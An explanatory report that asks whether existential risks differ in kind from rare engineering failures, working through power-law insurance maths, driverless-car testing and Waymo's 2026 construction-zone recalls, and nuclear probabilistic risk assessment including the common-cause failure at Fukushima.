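# Do Existential Risks Differ in Kind from the Rare Failures of Ordinary Engineering?

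## Where the distinction comes from and what it means

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Ordinary engineering also has rare disasters, and engineers, insurers and regulators have a well-tested method for dealing with them. They collect the failures, work out the causes, remove them and carry on. Many people who study existential risks hold that this method cannot be the main defence against them. Their reasons differ, and it matters which one is right.

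The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted risks by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which can be endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable loss or cope with it, while a terminal loss destroys its victims or cripples them permanently. A stolen car is personal and endurable, death is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade are not existential risks, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

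Bostrom concluded that existential risks cannot be managed by trial and error. People learned to live with car accidents, poisonous foods, influenza and industrial disasters because such things happened many times and left survivors to draw the lessons. With existential risks, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." People therefore have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before they have seen it do any harm, rather than wait to see what happens and then limit the damage.

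This report uses the term iterative improvement for the approach that Bostrom rejected for these risks, which is to run a system, see what fails, fix it and run it again. Even in ordinary engineering, this approach has difficulty with corner cases, which are unusual combinations of circumstances that a system handles badly. Each corner case is rare, but there are very many of them. In most engineering, a corner case causes a bounded loss, which has a known ceiling and leaves the wider system able to recover. Ruin is the opposite extreme, a loss that ends all further play, so that no later gain can make up for it. A gambler can recover from losing half a stake, but losing all of it with no way to borrow ends the game, whatever the odds on the next hand.

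In *What's Hard About Long Tails?* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a different account of where iterative improvement breaks down. Wentworth argued that fixing problems as they come up cannot handle long tails, the parts of a probability distribution containing rare outcomes far from the typical one. The post supported this with an imaginary fire insurer and an argument that driverless cars face too many distinct corner cases to fix one at a time. When a reader objected that real losses have an upper limit, Wentworth agreed and replied that long-tail problems in practice mostly come from many unrelated rare events. Each has significant but bounded consequences, and the trouble lies in their combined frequency. Wentworth named existential risk as the main exception: "There, it really is the magnitude of individual rare events which matters."

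Wentworth sets existential risk apart by the size of a single event, and Bostrom by the lack of a second chance. An event can have either property without the other. People can rebuild a city after an enormous fire, while a fire that does little damage can destroy the only copy of a manuscript for good. The insurer is a good example of the effect of size alone because its numbers are simple enough to work through in full.

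### The fire insurer

Wentworth's company takes in $2.5M a month. In most months claims are low, but about once a year it faces roughly $5M in claims, and about once a decade roughly $25M. In general, claims of around N million dollars arrive every N^1.5 months, which is about 11 months for $5M and 125 months for $25M. Wentworth gives the expected profit in a random month as "negative infinity", and the company eventually goes broke.

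The company then takes up fire prevention, and after each big fire it finds a way to prevent that kind of fire from recurring. Wentworth stipulates that fires of different sizes tend to have different kinds of causes, so preventing the once-a-year fires does little about the once-a-century ones. After a few decades, the $5M and $25M claims have almost disappeared, and 95% of all fires have gone with them. Wentworth gives the same answer as before for the expected profit, but the company has lost the "warning bells" that the middling fires used to provide.

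In a power law, the chance of a loss above x falls as x to the power of minus a, where a is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The mean is infinite when the exponent is 1 or below (Klar, 2023, *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*). Between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite.

The natural reading of Wentworth's schedule is that claims of at least $N million arrive once every N^1.5 months. The chance of such a claim in a given month is then N^-1.5, so the tail exponent a is 1.5. If the smallest monthly claim is $1M, the mean is a/(a − 1) = 1.5/0.5 = 3, or $3M a month. The company's average loss is therefore finite, at half a million dollars a month.

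The infinite expected loss comes from using the same number as the exponent of the probability density. Wentworth correctly notes that the mean is infinite when the density falls as x^-k, with k above 1 and no higher than 2. The density is the curve whose area gives the probabilities, and its exponent is always one more than the tail exponent, so a density exponent of 1.5 means a tail exponent of 0.5. With that tail exponent, claims of $25M or more would occur every five months instead of every ten years, so the schedule of claims and the infinite expected loss can't both describe the same company.

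Prevention affects the two companies very differently. For the one with an exponent of 1.5, claims above u million dollars contribute 3/√u million dollars to the mean, which is $0.6M when u is 25. If iterative improvement prevents every claim under $25M, the mean monthly claim therefore falls by four-fifths, from $3M to $0.6M, and an average loss of $0.5M a month becomes an average profit of $1.9M. Further progress is slower. To halve the remaining mean, the company would have to prevent every fire up to $100M, and fires between $25M and $100M happen only about once in twelve years, so it would wait a long time between chances to learn from one.

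With an exponent of 0.5, the mean is infinite both before and after the fixes. The two can be compared if we use the ceiling that the objecting reader proposed, which is the perhaps $10bn the company would pay if every insured building burned down. The mean monthly claim is then $199M. Preventing every claim under $25M lowers it to $195M, which leaves 98% of the expected loss. Wentworth's moral therefore holds for this company but not for the one with the published schedule of claims.

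The table below compares the two companies and adds a third at the boundary, with an exponent of exactly 1. The smallest claim is always $1 million, and where the ceiling applies, any claim above $10 billion counts as $10 billion.

| | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between claims of $25M or more | 125 months | 25 months | 5 months |
| Average gap between claims at the $10bn ceiling | 1,000,000 months | 10,000 months | 100 months |
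| Mean monthly claim, no ceiling | $3M | infinite | infinite |
| Mean monthly claim, $10bn ceiling | $2.98M | $10.2M | $199M |
| Capped mean that remains once no claim under $25M occurs | $0.58M (19%) | $7.0M (68%) | $195M (98%) |
| Share of the capped mean from claims above $1bn | 2.5% | 32% | 85% |

Without a ceiling on losses, the mean goes from finite to infinite at exponent 1, but a ceiling makes the change gradual. The share of the loss in claims above $1bn rises from 2.5% through 32% to 85%, and no point in that range looks like a border between two kinds of company. This counts against treating concentration of loss alone as a difference in kind.

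Real fire claims look much more like those of the company that prevention can help. *Testing the Pareto law through a Stein-Laplace characterization* (Bhati, Ebner and Khandelwal, 2026) fits power laws to 2,167 Danish fire-insurance claims from 1980 to 1990, a standard dataset in the statistics of extremes. The estimated exponent depends on the smallest claim included. Including all claims above one million kroner gives 1.26, but the power law fits badly at that threshold and every test rejects it. Thresholds from 1.5 to 5 million kroner give 1.37 to 1.42, and the 109 claims above 10 million give 1.61. Klar cites earlier analyses of the same data that estimate the exponent at between 1.4 and 2.0. At an exponent of 1.4, preventing every claim smaller than 25 times the minimum would leave about 28% of the mean.

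The evidence is less clear for some other kinds of insurance. Klar also looks at 40 losses from wind catastrophes, for which power-law fits give exponents between 0.605 and 0.791. An exponent below 1 implies an infinite mean. Standard tests had found no evidence against the power law. But the exponent that Klar's method implies rises from 0.79 for the full set to 1.26 for the 15 largest losses and 2.89 for the 10 largest, whereas under a true power law it would stay roughly constant. Klar concludes that the model is probably wrong. Forty losses are too few to settle whether the mean is finite, and whether prevention pays for an insurer may depend on that.

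### One large loss or many moderate ones

The insurer example reflects a general result about how unusually large totals arise. Wierman illustrates it in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* with a class of 50 students. Suppose their heights add up to about 300 feet, which is surprisingly tall for a class. Many of them are probably a little over six feet, perhaps because the basketball teams enrolled. Now suppose their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000. One student is probably a celebrity with around a million followers and the rest have ordinary numbers, rather than each student having about 20,000.

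*Catastrophes, Conspiracies, and Subexponential Distributions* (Nair, Wierman and Zwart, 2022) describes two ways a large total can arise. Under the conspiracy principle, it comes from many moderately large terms occurring together. Under the catastrophe principle, it comes from one very large term. Which principle applies depends on how fast the distribution's tail falls. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed if its tail falls at least as fast as some exponential curve. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the bell curve and any loss with a strict ceiling are light-tailed.

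The exact statement concerns the chance that, when several independent losses from the same source total more than some level t, the largest loss alone exceeds t. As t grows, that chance approaches 1 for power laws and most other common heavy-tailed distributions, and 0 for the common light-tailed ones. For example, if two losses each follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which is light-tailed, the chance is very close to 2/(1 + t), or 18% when the total is above 10 and 2% when it is above 100. Earthquake deaths are heavy-tailed. By the estimates that Nair and colleagues use, earthquakes killed about 320,000 people worldwide in 2010, about 316,000 of them in the Haiti earthquake.

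This sharpens the contrast that Wentworth drew in the comments. Corner cases with bounded losses follow the conspiracy pattern, in which a terrible year for a large fleet of machines is a year with unusually many accidents. If Wentworth is right, existential risk follows the catastrophe pattern, in which a single event causes most of the loss.

The theorem assumes independent losses, but a shared cause, such as one faulty part in every machine, can turn thousands of small losses into a single large one. Also, the worst disasters can come singly without accounting for most of the expected loss. Their share depends on the exponent, which has to be measured. The catastrophe principle holds for every power law, including that of the insurer with an exponent of 1.5. One fire will almost certainly cause most of the losses in that company's worst decade, yet claims above $1bn make up only 2.5% of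 its capped mean, and prevention works well for it.

### What a ceiling on losses changes

The reader who proposed the $10bn ceiling added that such a claim would come once in a million months, or about 83,000 years, and concluded that the company makes a profit after all. Another reader pointed out that an insurer owes no more than the sum of its policies, so the power law would fail above that sum even if it fit every claim on record. This reader argued that anyone who uses the infinite mean has to show that the power law holds for very large losses, and cannot just extend it from small ones.

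They are right that any ceiling, however high, makes the mean finite. But the rest of the $10bn argument mixes up the two companies again. A gap of a million months between $10bn claims corresponds to an exponent of 1.5. With that exponent, the mean is finite even without a ceiling, and the ceiling lowers it only from $3M to $2.98M, which is still more than the revenue of $2.5M. (The company could be profitable if its small claims were smaller than assumed here, but the ceiling would not be the reason.) With an exponent of 0.5, the ceiling does make an infinite mean finite, but the company pays out the full $10bn about once every eight years.

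The ceiling therefore has a large effect on one company's expected loss and almost none on the other's. Raising it to $20bn increases the mean monthly loss by about $6,000 at exponent 1.5, but from $199M to $282M at exponent 0.5. When the tail is that heavy, the expected loss depends largely on the ceiling, and few if any recorded losses will have come near it.

Statisticians have run into this problem with human deaths. Cirillo and Taleb, in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), found that the death tolls of historical pandemics look like draws from a distribution with an infinite mean. They call the infinity only apparent, since no disease can kill more people than are alive. To correct for this, they use a method that Taleb and Cirillo (2015) developed in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* for losses with a very wide but limited range. They rescale the data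 so that the upper limit becomes infinite, study the tail with the usual tools, and convert the answer back to the original scale. The result, which they call the shadow mean, is finite but typically higher than the average of the recorded events, because the rare events that dominate the mean have mostly not happened yet. For wars, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) gives a shadow mean almost three times the sample average when the smaller wars are included.

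Taleb and Cirillo name operational risk and environmental damage among other possible uses of the method. Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, objects that the stretching imposes a particular shape on the tail near the ceiling, when infinitely many other shapes would serve as well and each would give a different mean. Corral accepts that the mean is finite but disputes that the data can determine its value. This objection looks hard to answer, because no recorded pandemic or war has come anywhere near killing everyone.

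A ceiling on losses also means something different when the loss is human life. A claim at the ceiling is the worst thing that can happen to an insurer, but the rest of the world goes on. A death toll at the ceiling is human extinction, which is the event in dispute. Pointing out that losses have a ceiling therefore answers a claim about infinite sums but does little to address a worry about reaching the ceiling. The height of the ceiling is also debatable. Bostrom notes that if the welfare of future generations counts, the harm grows by a further factor, whose size depends on how much one discounts the future.

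A finite mean doesn't protect anyone from ruin either. Suppose the insurer with an exponent of 1.5 has prevented every claim under $25M and starts with $100M in reserve. It gains $1.9M in an average month, so after t months it holds roughly 100 + 1.9t million dollars, and a single claim larger than that would bankrupt it. The chance of such a claim in month t is (100 + 1.9t)^-1.5. Over all future months, those chances add up to about one in ten. This figure is rough because it leaves out the chance that several big fires fall close together. Before the fixes, eventual failure was certain because average claims exceeded revenue.

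Prevention has thus cut the chance of ruin from certainty to about 10% without stopping any of the fires that could cause it, because the money saved by the fixes became reserves. With an exponent of 0.5 and no ceiling, the same sum grows without limit and the company is bound to fail, as Wentworth said. Small fixes can protect against a large loss when they build up something that absorbs it, but no reserve can absorb a loss that takes everything.

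The distinction also depends on who bears the loss. Knight Capital, which came up in the discussion beneath Wentworth's post, was the largest high-frequency trader in US shares in 2012. On August 1 of that year, a botched software deployment sent unintended orders to the live market for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost so much that it could not survive as an independent firm. The loss to the stock market as a whole was bounded, and rival firms could study the bug and check their own systems for it. After an existential catastrophe, no one would be left to learn from the failure.

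### Four questions to ask of any hazard

The insurer's case shows that "rare and enormous" covers several properties that can vary separately. Four questions distinguish these properties, and the same questions apply to a driverless car, a nuclear reactor or an AI takeover.

1. *How much of the total loss lies in the largest event?* This is the property that Wentworth's exception turns on. If the share is small, as with the Danish fires, removing the common failures removes most of the harm. If it is 85%, a company can have an excellent record of fixing things and still face nearly all of its expected loss.

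2. *Is recovery possible, and for whom?* A large loss that leaves people able to rebuild still permits a second attempt, at a price. This is Bostrom's ground for ruling out trial and error, and it does not depend on any tail exponent. A hazard could have a modest expected loss and still allow only one mistake.

3. *Do smaller failures teach anything about the largest?* They can do so in two ways. A small failure may share a cause with a large one, so that fixing the first helps to prevent the second. Or the frequencies of small and middling failures may allow a statistician to extrapolate to the large ones, even where the causes differ. Wentworth's insurer is in an awkward position here. If different sizes of fire have different causes, the middling fires were never much of a warning, and one reader asked why preventing small fires should remove any warning of something as unrelated as a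 supervolcano. If they were a warning, the company could have learned from them. The best teacher may be a near miss, an event that could have become a disaster and did not, provided that it went down the same path the disaster would take. Whether AI takeover has any such rehearsals was already in dispute beneath the post, where the AI researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the long-tail argument applies to an AI that deliberately works against people.

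4. *Can anyone measure the odds?* With 2,167 claims, statisticians can place the Danish exponent within a fairly narrow range. With 40 storms they cannot agree on whether the mean exists. For human extinction the number of recorded cases is zero and, for as long as anyone is there to count, will stay zero. Bostrom accepts the consequence that people must act on their best subjective estimate, even where the true chance may later turn out to have been nil. An estimate of that kind rests on an argument instead of a count, and the argument can be wrong.

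## Driverless cars: many rare failures, each limited in size

Driving is the standard example of a danger that comes from many corner cases added together. A crash usually harms a few people at most, but a car meets so many unusual situations that its designers can't list them all. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Philip Koopman, who has worked on driverless-car safety for about 30 years, compares two stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole, a car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow". Signs, poles and people are all common in training data, but the right response depends on how they are combined.

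### How many ways can a car fail?

In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, Wentworth estimated the number of such combinations. Once engineers have fixed the easy problems, the remaining ones come from interactions between half a dozen subsystems. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a new kind of problem, there are 100^6, or a trillion, places where something can go wrong, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. If 30% of a car's problems are like this, Wentworth argued, engineers could spend millions of hours fixing them as they came up without noticeably reducing their number, and the failure rate would never get close to zero.

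A trillion is too high, because it counts each set of six subsystems once for every possible order. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets, which is still too many to fix one at a time. Suppose a car fails dangerously once in a million miles, and each set of six is equally likely to be the cause. Any given set then causes a failure about once in 1.2 quadrillion miles. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so even if every car in the country ran the same software, each particular failure would occur about once in 400 years.

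The argument's weak point is its assumption that the possible failures are equally likely. One reader replied to Wentworth that having many possible failures doesn't make them likely. The reader said real failures look more like software mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. If a few hundred ordinary confusions cause most crashes, engineers can find and fix them.

Koopman had already worked out how much this matters. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a 2018 abstract, warns that a heavy-tailed supply of surprises could stop a "drive/fail/fix" process from ever reaching acceptable safety. (The heavy tail here is a very large number of rare kinds of surprise, whereas for the fire insurer it was the size of the losses.) In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once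 per million miles on average:

- In the first case there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each turns up once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all.
- In the second case there are 100,000 kinds, and each turns up once in 100 billion miles. The same billion miles reveals about 1% of them. Fixing every one of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

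Halving the failure rate in the second case would take about 69 billion miles of testing. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by their failure rates at the start of testing.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Engineers also have to show that the car is safe enough, which is a separate problem from making it safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated the amount of driving needed to show this. Their benchmark was the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

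A car that matches the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles has a chance R = 1 − 1.09/100,000,000 of completing any one mile without a death, and a chance R^n of completing n miles without one. A death-free test shows with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than human drivers if a car at the human rate would get that far without a death only 5% of the time. Setting R^n = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(R), or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

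For rare events, the required mileage is always close to 3 divided by the failure rate per mile. This is a minimum, because a single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, and an 80% chance of detecting that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulation and other forms of testing, pilot studies, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

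The calculation uses only the car's mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list on system safety objected that any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in the vehicle in advance. The contributor and colleagues therefore ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports having driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. At the 2013 national fatality rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone.

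The evidence on injuries is much better. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 182 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. It had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, about 3 instead of 58. Because there were only three such crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, allowing for chance alone.

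Waymo takes its own figures from the crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and includes crashes that other drivers caused. For the human benchmark, it uses police reports and mileage data from the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rate for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers.

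Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. The benchmark leaves out freeways, the cities get little or no snow, and Waymo lacks the data to adjust for time of day. Waymo also pools results from many versions of its software, so a recent change for the worse would take time to show up in the totals.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, made its own comparison. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. To make the crash counts comparable, the researchers judged which of 736 crashes across several companies a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They judged that 22% would have been reported, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no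 human driver.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. Waymo began limited operation in Austin only in 2024, so the figure for that city comes from a small sample and is weak evidence either way. The IIHS study is also not fully independent, because it used mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily. Other companies don't disclose theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

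### Does the record refute Wentworth?

Wentworth predicted that iterative improvement would never bring the failure rate close to zero, and the 182 injury crashes fit that prediction. But Wentworth also argued that iterative improvement could not deliver most of the value of a technology like this one, which looks wrong for driving if iterative improvement is what Waymo did. Another participant in the discussion had suggested that value depends on a threshold, where failures become rare enough that people start to use the product, and the investment that follows makes failures rarer still. Human drivers crash often enough to put that threshold within reach. A driverless car could stop improving at a failure rate well above zero and still be much safer than the average driver.

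Besides learning from past failures, Waymo could use safety measures that generalise, meaning that they also prevent failures nobody has seen yet. One commenter pointed out that human drivers have fallback rules such as "don't hit things", which work even when the driver can't identify the thing. Koopman described an engineering counterpart in 2018, in which a machine-learning system drives the car and a simpler checker intervenes whenever the car leaves a region that engineers have defined as safe. Engineers build and verify the checker by traditional methods. A single check can cover a huge number of combinations, because it doesn't depend on what caused the problem.

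Waymo says it tests every new software release against set criteria for the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. It also prepares a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Much of its driving takes place in simulation. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. On the road, a car in an unusual situation can contact a remote human assistant for help.

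Waymo's safety data don't separate the effects of these methods, so they can't show how safe the cars would be if engineers had only fixed failures one at a time. Koopman thinks that by using remote assistants, companies admit they cannot train cars for every corner case. On that view, the safety record is that of computer and human drivers combined. The combination works only if the car detects that it needs help, but machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for.

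### The construction zones of 2026

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that "the edge cases are different" on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). One of its engineering directors noted that collisions are also more severe at freeway speeds.

The first trouble came on April 11, 2026, when a Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled planned closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day and decided on June 8 to recall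 all 3,871 vehicles that could drive themselves on freeways. It updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority over other hazards and slow down when uncertain. Freeway rides resumed on June 25.

The failures came back in the fall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo narrowed the conditions under which its cars could use freeways on November 6, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Three more cars entered a coned-off construction area on November 9. Two days later the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere else. On November 19 Waymo filed a new recall for closed lanes, covering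 4,488 vehicles, and as of November 30 it had no permanent remedy.

These failures don't look like the billion rare combinations in Wentworth's argument. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* points out that construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways. Waymo had already seen its cars enter them 13 times by June. The process failed at the last step, because the cars failed again after engineers released a fix.

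Two other problems also continued after Waymo tried to fix them. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they passed stopped school buses, and most of the violations that NHTSA is now examining happened after the company said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A software patch failed to keep cars out of flooded roads, and Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in May. Koopman speculates that the cause may be end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system handles the whole driving task. If such a system learns a bad behaviour, engineers may struggle to find training data that will change it.

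Another possible explanation, closer to Wentworth's, is that these failures are separate corner cases that share a name. In April the cars drove past ramp signs, in May they passed between cones, and in the fall some of the closures they missed were marked by patrol cars or construction vehicles. If so, each fix could have worked without preventing the next failure. In June, Waymo said that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both, which fits either explanation.

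None of the closed-lane incidents involved a collision or an injury, so they add nothing to Waymo's crash statistics, which in any case measure performance on surface streets. But they were especially useful near misses, because a car that enters a work zone at speed could easily go on to hit a worker. The DMV treated them as evidence of an "imminent hazard" and acted without waiting for an injury.

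### One fault in every car

Five cars failed in the same way on April 19, seven on May 18, and three on November 9. When one human driver makes a mistake, thousands of others don't usually make the same one, but according to Waymo's June filing, 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

Shared software can make the worst day far worse without changing the average number of failures. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one car fails per day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about one in nine million. If a single software fault causes all the failures, no car fails on about 999 days out of 1,000, and every car fails on the remaining day.

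The size of the fleet limits how many people could die on such a day. If all 4,488 cars crashed at once and each crash killed four people, about 18,000 people would die, or a little over half the 32,719 who died on American roads in 2013. That would be a national disaster, but the country would recover from it. The limit rises with the number of cars that run the same software, and it would be far too high to be reassuring if one company's software drove every car in the country.

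Long before that point, the loss would depend on how many cars met the trigger at the same time and how quickly someone stopped them. A badly marked work zone affects only the cars that pass it, but a faulty update or a cyberattack could reach the whole fleet. Releasing updates gradually limits the damage because the first cars to fail provide a warning for the rest. Waymo took about two weeks to install its June update on every affected car. Keeping cars with different software on the road helps for the same reason.

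Remote assistance offers less protection when many cars fail at once for the same reason, because the company then needs far more staff to help them. Koopman urges companies to plan for power cuts, hurricanes and earthquakes. A power outage in San Francisco has already caused Waymo's cars to shut down, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

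### A response that fits limited losses

Because each loss is limited, companies and regulators can let the cars onto the road before anyone has proved them safe, provided that they expand in steps and keep control of each one. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and added freeways later. Regulators can also reverse a step without ending the programme. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that California's DMV changed Waymo's permit to exclude freeways but left its service on surface streets alone. The DMV wants proof that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction.

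This approach depends on good counts of both crashes and miles. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The rate shows whether the cars are improving, and the total shows how much harm occurs in the city. IIHS considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously.

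A company that owns its whole fleet and can change its software remotely can carry out a recall unusually fast. But the school-bus and construction-zone failures show that installing an update on every car doesn't guarantee that the defect is gone, so regulators have to keep counting the same failure after the recall.

Compensation covers some of the harm that remains. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that liability works better than a ban for driverless cars, because lawsuits turn the risk into a cost for the company that can reduce it. Kalra and Paddock suggested that developers, insurers, the government and consumers share liability during pilot studies. So far, near misses give companies little financial incentive to reduce the risk. Waymo offered three free rides, worth up to $40 each, to a passenger whose car had driven through a construction zone with police in pursuit. A serious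 crash would cost it far more, and in June 2025 a severely injured cyclist sued the company after a passenger opened a Waymo door into her path.

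## Nuclear power: one accident that outweighs the rest

The harm from driving comes from many separate crashes, and a company with enough miles can measure how often they happen. Nuclear power is also ordinary engineering. Its engineers know their machines well, regulators have decades of records, and most failures hurt nobody. But on March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) attribute nearly 60% of the damage from 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 to that one event. The size of a single rare event can therefore matter most in ordinary engineering too, not only in existential risk.

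### How engineers calculate the odds of a meltdown

Reactor meltdowns are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability by counting them, so engineers calculate it from smaller failures that happen more often. In this method, called probabilistic risk assessment or probabilistic safety analysis, they list the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and combine the probabilities of the individual failures.

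Engineers needed more than 20 years to find a workable way to calculate the odds of a reactor catastrophe, according to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). At first, American safety advisers wanted to keep an empty zone around each reactor. The zone's radius in miles would be 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, or five miles for a 250-megawatt reactor. In 1953 General Electric's statisticians proposed calculating the odds instead, but the company had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail. In the 1960s a government contractor put the chance of a catastrophe at between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year, which was too optimistic for anyone to believe.

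The first full assessment was the Reactor Safety Study, known by its document number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team of more than 50 people, and the NRC published the final report in October 1975. An assessment of this kind has four steps:

1. *Initiating events.* Analysts list the disturbances that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of power from the grid, and estimate how often each one happens.
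2. *Event trees.* For each disturbance, they set out the safety systems that should respond. The tree branches at each system, depending on whether it works or fails, and each path through the tree is a possible accident.
3. *Fault trees.* To find the chance that a system fails, they work backwards to the broken parts and human mistakes that could disable it. If any one fault is enough, the chances roughly add up. If several independent faults must occur together, the chances multiply.
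4. *Core damage frequency.* They multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in core damage, then add up the paths. Core damage means that the fuel is in such a bad state that its radioactive material could seriously affect public health if it escaped.

Further stages estimate how much radioactive material would escape and what harm it would do.

A hypothetical plant loses grid power once every 20 years. It then needs one of its two diesel generators or, if both are unavailable, a steam-driven pump that can cool the core until power returns. Each generator has a 1% chance of failing to start and a 1% chance of being out for repairs, so it is unavailable about 2% of the time. The chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. The pump fails one time in ten.

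| What happens after the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.05 × 0.9996 | about 0.05 | core safe |
| Both generators fail, pump works | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.9 | 18 in a million | core safe |
| Both generators fail, pump fails | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 | 2 in a million | core damage |

This plant would suffer core damage about once in 500,000 years. Real assessments are far larger than this example. The one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland covers more than 200 initiating events and millions of sequences (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018, *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*).

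### When one cause disables every backup

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 is correct only if the generators fail independently. Suppose there is also a one-in-500 chance that a single maintenance mistake has disabled both. The chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to 0.0024, and core damage becomes six times as frequent, at 12 in a million per year. Now suppose that once in 10,000 years a tsunami cuts the grid connection and floods both generators and the pump. That adds 100 in a million per year, more than eight times as much as all the other causes combined. Installing ten more generators in the same basement would hardly reduce the total, because the tsunami would flood them too.

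Raju (2014) points out in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* that Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years.

The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated a core damage frequency of about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). According to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), TEPCO left out earthquakes, tsunamis and all other causes from outside the plant. It also treated each reactor separately and assumed that a neighbouring one could supply power. The tsunami left units 1, 2 and 3 without that backup power.

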